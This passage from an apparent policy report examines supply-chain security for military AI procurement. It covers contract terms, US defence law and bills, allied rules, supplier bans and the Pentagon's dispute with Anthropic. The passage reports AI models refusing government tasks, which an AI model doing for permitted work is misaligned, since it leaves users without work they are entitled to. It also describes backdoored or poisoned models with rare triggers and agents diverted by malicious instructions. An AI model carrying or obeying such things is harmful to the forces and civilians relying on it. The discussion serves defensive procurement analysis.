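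Testing delays improvements. If the contractor issues a new version every month and the office needs two weeks to test it, units would spend about half of each month using a version the contractor has already replaced. The office could test small changes to the display more quickly than changes to the weights, and it will need an emergency route for urgent fixes. An attacker might try to use that route, so the office should send an emergency update to a few units first and finish the full test afterwards.

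### Requiring incident reports

Suppliers may learn of a compromise long before a unit sees its effects. A contract can require them to report any suspected tampering with data, weights, tools or accounts, without waiting for proof. The Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, for example, would give a company 72 hours after discovery to report a supply-chain compromise or poisoned data, and seven days to report a backdoor or a serious vulnerability. The company would have to identify the affected model and state whether anyone had changed its weights, training data or software.

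Notification periods can add up along a supply chain. If a labelling firm has 72 hours to tell the fine-tuning contractor, and the contractor has another 72 hours to tell the program office, the warning may take six days to reach the office. The Targeting AI contract should require each subcontractor to notify the office directly.

A supplier that expects to lose its contract over a suspicious error will be tempted to call it a bug. The subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, dated May 2026, would address this by letting contractors, subcontractors at every level, soldiers and civilian staff report AI incidents in good faith without being punished for the report itself. The supplier could still face consequences for any sabotage or negligence the report revealed. The draft would also give officials access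 to the logs and model information they need to investigate.

Reporting takes up the supplier's legal and engineering time, and the government needs people to read the reports. If the rule covers every odd output, those readers could miss a real warning. The office can limit the burden by giving examples of what to report and by accepting a short first notice, with details to follow.

### Keeping the right to withdraw

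The office needs the right to suspend the system on reasonable suspicion of sabotage. If it had to prove sabotage first, a unit might have to keep using a dangerous model for months. The contract should let the office stop payments for the suspended function, keep the evidence, run an earlier version and hand the data to another contractor. It should also bar the supplier from switching the system off remotely or deleting the records during a dispute.

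These rights protect against dependence on one supplier only if the buyer has another model to switch to. The Pentagon faced this problem with Maven, which relied on a single model. For the Targeting AI, the office could pay a second contractor to maintain a simpler model, built on a different base model, and have a unit use it in exercises twice a year. This standby could be the most expensive of the security terms because it needs its own training, tests and updates.

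Suppliers will charge more if a false alarm can cut off their income, so the buyer could offer to pay part of the fee during an investigation and the rest if the supplier is found not to be at fault.

### Lugo and Davis's study of US buying rules

Since 2020 the US Department of Defense has had a separate process for buying software, called the Software Acquisition Pathway. It has a planning phase, in which the program office writes its strategies for buying, testing, security and support, and an execution phase of repeated development and delivery. Lugo and Davis examined whether the pathway and its related guidance give program offices clear enough instructions for buying AI.

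Two hypothetical programs were taken through the planning phase, the Targeting AI and a conventional application that plans fuel-efficient flights from aircraft data, weather and airspace restrictions. If the guidance was vague for both, the problem lay in the pathway generally, but if it was vague only for the Targeting AI, AI was the likely reason.

For each program, they considered five episodes, meaning planning tasks that the office would have to complete. They rated the guidance "explicit" if it gave a direct instruction, a responsible person, a trigger for a decision or required content. "Partial" meant that the guidance was relevant but too general for offices to apply consistently, and "absent" meant that there was nothing useful. The Targeting AI received these ratings:

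| Episode | Rating | What the guidance provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | Protection of data and early planning for rights | Minimum content on data origin, label quality and dataset versions |
| Testing and assurance | Explicit | AI-specific advice on measuring performance in varied conditions | Full inclusion of that advice in the pathway's core rules |
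| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | Security checks throughout the system's life | A required record linking data, weights, software and each fielded release |
| Management after delivery | Partial | Terms for monitoring and updates | Clear triggers for detecting drift, retraining and renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | Principles on responsibility and intended use | A required plan or review confirming that operators can override the system |

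Guidance was not rated absent for any of the five episodes, and for the flight planner it was generally sufficient in all five. Lugo and Davis conclude that the Pentagon has most of the necessary policies somewhere but has not turned them into standard documents and decisions for program offices.

The explicit rating for testing means only that the guidance gives clear directions. It does not measure how many faults the tests would find. A program office could follow clear instructions for testing the Targeting AI in rain and darkness and still miss a backdoor whose trigger never appeared. The rating also depends on supplementary advice from the Pentagon's AI office, which a program office might overlook.

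Lugo and Davis recommend a special route for AI within the existing pathway. They would add an annex on training and test data to the data strategy, and require the support strategy to state what triggers monitoring, retraining, rollback and new approval. Each release would need a record linking its weights to specific versions of the data. They also want the department to collect lessons from programs at fixed review points so that offices can use each other's solutions.

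This desk study relies on one analyst's ratings, and nobody measured whether a second expert would agree. It did not examine real contracts or follow a program into development. It uses documents collected in November 2025, a month before the United States passed two new legal requirements on AI security.

### US law in force

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets US defence policy. The fiscal 2026 version became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gave the secretary of defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must address model tampering, supply-chain attacks and malicious code hidden in model files, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring.

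The secretary also had to review the department's existing practices and report to Congress by 31 August 2026. The report had to cover staff use of unauthorised AI and of models from foreign countries of concern. Section 1512 does not require the department to publish either document, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether it met the deadlines.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Department of Defense to develop a security framework that covers data poisoning, insider threats and tampering. The department must then make contractors follow the framework by changing the defence procurement regulations or taking similar action. The framework applies to weights, source code, training data and the software used to evaluate a model. It covers companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the department, which would include the Targeting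 AI's fine-tuning contractor and cloud host.

A developer that publishes a base model for anyone to download has no such agreement, and a labelling firm that works only for the contractor may not have one either. The office could impose requirements on the labelling firm through terms in the subcontract, but it would have no contractual power over the base model's developer.

The framework must prioritize the most capable AI systems, which skilled attackers are most likely to want. That makes sense for preventing theft, but a small image model with a backdoor could do more damage on the battlefield than a much more capable office assistant. Section 1513 also requires security in proportion to the harm from tampering, so officials could still give the small model high priority.

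Congress required a progress update on the framework, also by 16 June 2026, but set no deadline for the framework itself. The department has to build on existing schemes where it can, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which contractors demonstrate that they protect sensitive information. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that officials were using contractors' comments to prepare reforms to the scheme in September 2026.

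Other parts of the same act support independent testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a new team that must write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including test procedures and security requirements. The act also bars the secretary from eliminating certain cyber red teams without first giving Congress a formal certification.

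### Proposals before Congress

The fiscal 2027 defence act was not yet law in early December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, and the House released its own version the same day. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not settled all their differences.

The House bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes a pilot programme for automated tools that manage data security in AI systems. Such tools usually find where an organisation keeps sensitive data and who can access it. They could show that too many people had permission to edit the Targeting AI's training images, but they would not detect a false label.

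The House Armed Services Committee's subcommittee draft from May went further, although drafts often change before a final vote. Besides the incident-reporting programme, it would create a process for putting new AI models on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of public release. The process would include adversarial testing, a supply-chain risk assessment and a register of versions. Thirty days may be enough to scan a model and test it on office tasks, but not to trace the origin of its training data. The target applies to department-wide platforms and would not set the schedule for a system installed on a vehicle.

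The Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced, would set minimum conditions for approving high-consequence systems, including realistic testing, documented limits, fallback procedures, logs and continuous monitoring. None of these conditions specifically requires a check on where the weights or training data came from, so a targeting AI with a well-hidden backdoor could meet them all.

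The bill's reporting duty is also narrower than its approval rules. It applies to companies that develop or provide a "frontier" model, which the secretary would designate from among general-purpose and other large-scale models. If the Targeting AI used only a small, specialised image model, its contractor might not have to report a poisoned dataset. The department would add the reporting clause to covered companies' existing and new contracts. It would also have to notify Congress within seven days of receiving a first report.

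Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act in October 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes rules for companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to some further conditions. These companies would have to tell the department who can access their model weights and training, and report any sabotage or unauthorised access. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate and complete. The bill has the same 72-hour and seven-day limits as the earlier one.

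Knowing who has access would help the program office guard against insiders, who are well placed to plant a working backdoor. But an insider at a small labelling firm can do as much harm to the Targeting AI as one at a large developer, and the $100 million threshold would probably exclude the small firm. Even if both bills passed, the program office would still need its own terms for subcontractors.

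### British and NATO requirements

The UK Ministry of Defence issued the directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It tells project teams how to apply the ministry's ethical principles for AI throughout a system's life, with more scrutiny for riskier uses. It also makes named senior officers responsible for this work. Besides security, it covers topics such as legal duties, safety, human control and bias.

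JSP 936 directs the ministry's own organisation, so a supplier takes on its requirements only when a project team writes them into a contract. Two teams could therefore ask for different access to the same company's model. Section 1513 is meant to produce common rules for US contractors, which would make the demands on them more predictable once the rules exist.

In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of military AI. They include reliability and traceability, but do not give a buyer a right to a model's weights or training records. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard in 2023. The joint guidance from New Zealand, Australia and their partners is more technical, but it is also voluntary.

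Differences in access matter when allies share a system. If one country bought the Targeting AI with full access and supplied it to others as a finished product, the others would depend on that country's checks. A friendly government may itself weaken the product, as Crypto AG's customers learned. Each ally could at least ask for the file's hash, the bill of materials and permission to run its own scanner.

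### The cost in speed and suppliers

The strictest terms could leave an armed force worse off. If checks take six months, units may go to war with an old model, or with none, while the enemy uses a newer one. Some suppliers will refuse to share their weights or training records, and if only a few companies accept the terms, more military systems will depend on the same models and one backdoor could affect them all.

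In Section 1513, Congress required the secretary to weigh any slowing of AI development and deployment against the reduction in risk when setting security rules for contractors. The law does not specify how much delay a given amount of protection justifies, and the comparison is difficult because nobody knows how often a state would attempt a supply-chain attack.

Scaling the requirements to the possible harm avoids much of the delay. Suppose a ministry buys 100 AI tools a year, and that a full examination takes ten specialists six months while a basic check takes two people two weeks. Fully examining all 100 tools would take 6,000 person-months. If only five need the full examination and the other 95 get the basic check, the total is about 395 person-months.

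The fixed cost of paperwork would also be a heavier burden on small contracts. If the evidence costs $500,000 to prepare, that is 0.25% of a $200 million contract but 25% of a $2 million one. The ministry could pay for the evidence separately, so that a small firm does not have to raise its price to cover the expense or drop out. It could also publish standard terms, so that suppliers do not have to negotiate a different set with every program office.

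Scaling checks to each tool's apparent risk lets an attacker choose the tool that gets the least scrutiny. A seemingly harmless meeting assistant on the same network as the Targeting AI's training data could, if compromised, help someone alter the images. The ranking therefore has to reflect what a tool can reach as well as what it does. Keeping the assistant off that network may cost less than examining it as thoroughly as a targeting system.

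A supplier that refuses deeper access can still sell to the ministry for lower-risk work. The ministry could use its model over a network connection to summarise public documents or draft routine letters, while the supplier keeps the weights. For the Targeting AI, the refusal should count heavily against the supplier, because an office that can see only the outputs has few ways to find a hidden fault before the enemy uses it.

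## Choosing and excluding suppliers

If a program office cannot inspect a component well enough, it can refuse to buy from the supplier. Exclusion is quick because it requires no weights, scanner or training records. But it judges the company or country behind the component, and a supplier the office trusts can still deliver a tampered model.

### US restrictions on Chinese AI

The fiscal 2026 defence act prohibits US intelligence agencies from using AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, according to Toh (2025) in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*. The act also directs the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. Section 889 of an earlier defence act similarly restricts government purchases from Huawei, ZTE and other Chinese companies. Just Security cites this restriction as a sign that the US government already treats foreign control of critical technology as a security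 concern.

Public tests of DeepSeek's models have found weak security and political bias, which are different from a planted backdoor. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST, reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their tasks. Any attacker could exploit this weakness. The centre also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did, a bias that appears openly when testers ask about the right subjects.

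In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws about 19% of the time on ordinary requests, but about 27% of the time when the request mentioned a customer in Tibet. The mention of Tibet acted somewhat like a trigger, but CrowdStrike did not conclude that anyone had planted this behaviour. It suggested that the flaws might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. An attacker would want a far more dependable trigger, like the stop-sign stickers that worked at least 90% of the time.

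Banning a supplier's model can be reasonable even if no one has demonstrated a backdoor in it. Chinese law obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work, and a weak scan that finds nothing would do little to reassure a buyer who already strongly suspects a backdoor. That suspicion is a good reason to keep the model out of a targeting system, but it does not show that the model contains a backdoor.

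### What a ban by country misses

An American contractor could download an open-weight Qwen model, whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba publishes for anyone to use, fine-tune it on military reports and sell it under a new name. The supplier would be American, but the base model, and any backdoor that survived the fine-tuning, would come from China. An accurate bill of materials would list the base model. A procurement office that had the weights could also compare them with those of well-known Chinese models, because fine-tuning usually leaves most weights close to their original values. If the contractor offered only network access, it could hide the model's origin more easily.

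Domestic software also has foreign contributors. Just Security describes a surveillance or targeting drone whose camera images pass through OpenCV, an open-source image-processing library, and then through machine-learning software that relies on hundreds of smaller packages maintained by people around the world. In 2025 one such package, easyjson, drew scrutiny because of its links to engineers at VK, a Russian technology company whose chief executive was under US sanctions, although nobody found malicious code in it. A rule based on nationality would not have helped against the XZ Utils backdoor, because nobody has publicly established who planted it.

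Just Security recommends that program offices, with help from counterintelligence staff, find out who can approve changes to the software in their most critical systems. Offices could not do this for every package in every system, and an unfamiliar contributor is usually harmless, but the review would at least help them decide which packages to examine first.

A ban also doesn't stop a foreign intelligence service from recruiting a labeller or engineer at a trusted American contractor. A company's owners can also be hidden. Crypto AG's customers bought from a company in neutral Switzerland and later learned that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned it. A ban could help an attacker if staff then checked the remaining suppliers less carefully.

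### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon has also excluded an American company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In March 2026 it labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after a disagreement over what the military could use the models for. The Pentagon usually applies this label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

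US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company believed Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with surveillance data.

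In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, argued that no company should hold a veto over military operations. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth issued the formal supply-chain risk designations.

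Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memorandum that justified the decision. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that the system might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The Pentagon's stated reasons did not include a claim that Anthropic had already secretly tampered with Claude.

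### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws. The law firm Jones Walker explains that challenges to the two designations went to different courts, so the second ruling was not an appeal from the first.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
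| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation set aside on 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld on 25 September 2026 |

In the first case, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California held that section 3252 was aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. By then the government had retreated from its claim that the company could interfere with a model already in use. Anthropic's undisputed evidence was that a Claude model does not change after installation, and that the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what military staff type into it.

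The government argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version of Claude. Lin found no basis for expecting this, and pointed out that many suppliers could hide an unwanted function in an update. Government lawyers conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other black-box model. Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because Michael had emailed Anthropic on 4 March to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, but left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else.

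The second court reached the opposite result under the broader law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held by two votes to one that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

The majority also held that section 4713 does not require a bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered that the definition depends on what a company does, not why. The judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

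### Whether a supplier's influence is a security risk

The government's argument starts from the fact that whoever trains a model shapes what it will do. Anthropic acknowledges that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the D.C. Circuit noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing work for government users. Each new version gives the supplier another chance to add a restriction. The Pentagon could keep an old version that it had already tested, but the court's majority reasoned that the military cannot rely on AI "trapped in amber".

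A commander also needs to know that a system will work during an operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, and Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. A model's refusal in combat may endanger troops whether it comes from malice or principle. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential system.

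Anthropic replied that Claude has no back door or remote "kill switch". Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. One refusal the government cited involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the designation, Anthropic told the Pentagon that it had no objection to Claude's use in the disputed operation. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new version without Anthropic's supervision before the military uses it.

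Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the broader law more narrowly than her colleagues did. Because "manipulate" appears in the law alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she concluded that it refers to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor that honestly and openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. Bot Mutiny reports her warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

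Every company that trains models for the Pentagon can change the next version of its model, which is the power that worried the Pentagon about Anthropic. Replacing Anthropic with OpenAI or Google would give that power to a different company. The Pentagon may have good reasons to trust one company more than another, but those reasons concern the company's conduct, because the technology is much the same. Testing each version should reveal a model that often refuses military tasks, but it could easily miss hidden behavior set off by a rare trigger.

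A program office can manage a restriction that the supplier discloses much more easily than a backdoor. It can read the restriction before signing the contract, test how the model responds, and choose another product for the prohibited tasks. The office cannot take these steps for a backdoor if it does not know the trigger exists.

### The position since the rulings

Anthropic remained excluded after its victory in California. On 3 September, Michael said that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). The D.C. Circuit then upheld the designation under the broader law.

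On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

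Even a strict supply-chain risk designation may leave gaps. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that government lawyers said the designation under section 3252 would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. The Pentagon could therefore have removed Claude from its networks and still received code that Claude had written.

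### Closed, open-weight and military-only models

Once the program office decides which suppliers to consider, it must choose what kind of model to buy. The main options differ in what the office can inspect and whom it has to trust.

| Type of model | What the buyer can inspect | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Closed commercial | Outputs, and sometimes more if the contract allows it | The developer's weights, training data and updates, and often its host |
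| Open-weight | The weights and architecture, on the buyer's own machines | The developer's training data and methods, unless it publishes them |
| Military-only | Potentially the data, code, weights and every training step | The military's own staff and contractors, and any outside data, software and chips |

A closed model can run on computers other than its developer's. Anthropic supplied each version of Claude to the Pentagon or a contractor, which ran it without the company's involvement. This arrangement prevents the developer from secretly changing a model in use, but it does not reveal how the developer trained it.

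*Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, published by the US think tank CSIS, sets out the advantages of open-weight models for defence. The military can run them on its own machines, and outside researchers can examine their weights. Several companies can also compete to retrain and maintain the same model, so the military depends less on the original developer.

CSIS compares buying AI models to buying aircraft. For its new assault aircraft, the US Army turned down a bid that was $3.6 billion lower and chose a manufacturer that gave it full access to the technical data needed for maintenance. A model's weights serve a similar purpose, because another company cannot easily retrain the model without them. But an engineer cannot learn what each weight does by reading the weights, whereas technical drawings show what each part of an aircraft is for.

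CSIS counts a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer keeps the training data secret. A buyer could scan such a model but could not search its training data for poisoned examples. An enemy can also download the model and look for weaknesses. Public scrutiny helps, but it did not stop people from downloading the malicious models that Düzgün found on Hugging Face.

Banning Chinese suppliers makes open-weight models less attractive. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, so an armed force that excludes them has to accept a less capable open model or go back to a closed one. CSIS asked whether Chinese open models would take over if American developers left the market.

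### The case for separate military models

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that armed forces may need to keep their AI separate from commercial models altogether. They are concerned about foundation models, which are large general-purpose models. Companies fine-tune these models on military data, but the original versions remain available to everyone, including enemies.

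An enemy who sends the public version many inputs and studies the outputs may be able to recover some of its training data or train a copy that behaves much the same way. These attacks work over a network, so Khlaaf and colleagues think keeping the weights secret gives little protection. For the Targeting AI, an enemy could look for a camouflage pattern that fools the public base model, then paint it on real vehicles in the hope that the military version has inherited the weakness.

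Personal data is another reason to separate military systems from commercial foundation models. Companies train these models on information about ordinary people, which they collect from the web or buy from data brokers. Khlaaf and colleagues warn that an enemy could use a model containing such data to help select people as targets. They therefore want developers to remove personal data from training sets as well as insulate military systems from commercial models.

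Separation would also shorten the supply chain. If the military trained the Targeting AI's image model from scratch, the model could not inherit a backdoor from a commercial base model. Khlaaf and colleagues add that a model built for one narrow military task can do it better than a general model.

In later work, Khlaaf argues that military AI should have to meet the same kind of safety thresholds as other dangerous systems. During the Cold War, engineers and governments set limits on the risk they would accept from nuclear systems, and defence systems still must meet such limits. Khlaaf accuses AI companies of replacing established safety methods with their own vague ones, and of using talk of an arms race to justify lower standards.

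A limit on the rate of dangerous errors would put the burden of proof on the supplier. If the limit were one in a million uses, the supplier would have to show about three million trials without a dangerous error, and a backdoor with a rare trigger could still go undetected. A strictly applied limit could rule out large opaque models for the most dangerous jobs.

The threshold would need to account for what replaces the AI. If a unit without the Targeting AI went back to relying on tired analysts who made more mistakes, a strict threshold could increase the danger to civilians and troops.

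### What separation would cost

Separation would be cheapest for small, specialised models. A ministry could probably afford to train its own vehicle recogniser, though it might perform worse in snow or smoke than one based on millions of commercial photographs. By contrast, CSIS reports that leading companies have spent tens of billions of dollars developing and running their most advanced general-purpose models. A ministry that gave up such models would lose office tools like those on GenAI.mil.

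Even a much smaller language model would be hard to isolate completely. A large armed force could afford the computing power to train one, but it would not have the trillions of words of training text. It would have to collect most of that text from the public web, where an attacker might already have planted poisoned pages.

A secret model would also have fewer reviewers. Suppose each reviewer independently had a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one would find it is over 99% with 500 outside researchers examining a public model, but only about 18% with 20 security-cleared specialists examining a secret one. Real reviewers often use the same tools and miss the same things, so the public model's advantage would be smaller, but the ministry would still lose help it could not easily replace. It would also depend more heavily on each of its specialists, any of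 whom might be the insider.

The program office for the Targeting AI could combine the options. It might train the image model separately, since an error there could lead directly to an attack, and use an open-weight language model to summarise reports for analysts. It would then have to make sure that someone checked the original report before a target was added to the list on the basis of a summary.

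### Relying on one supplier

Every exclusion leaves fewer suppliers to choose from, and the market is already small. CSIS warns that the cost of data, chips and specialist staff favours large companies and could reduce competition further. Toh notes that the US military depends on a handful of contractors for its AI, and sometimes on just one.

Dependence on a supplier can make problems harder to correct, because the buyer has less power to demand access or leave. Toh cites an Army battlefield communications system built by Anduril, Palantir and other companies. The Army's chief technology officer found that it was a "black box" and that the Army could not control who had access to what. The Army has since said it has dealt with these deficiencies.

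Using several suppliers makes it more likely that at least one is compromised, but each compromise affects fewer systems. Suppose a ministry has ten systems, and each supplier has a 2% chance of delivering a backdoored model. If one supplier provides all ten, there is a 2% chance that every system is compromised. If five suppliers provide two each, there is an almost 10% chance that at least one supplier is compromised, but each compromise affects only two systems. The average number of compromised systems is the same in both cases.

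For an office assistant, the ministry might prefer the single supplier, because it can concentrate its checks on one company. For targeting systems, losing all ten at the start of a war could be far worse than losing two, so it makes sense to accept a higher chance of a smaller failure. The ministry gets this benefit only if the suppliers are independent. If all five fine-tune the same base model, one backdoor could still reach all ten systems.
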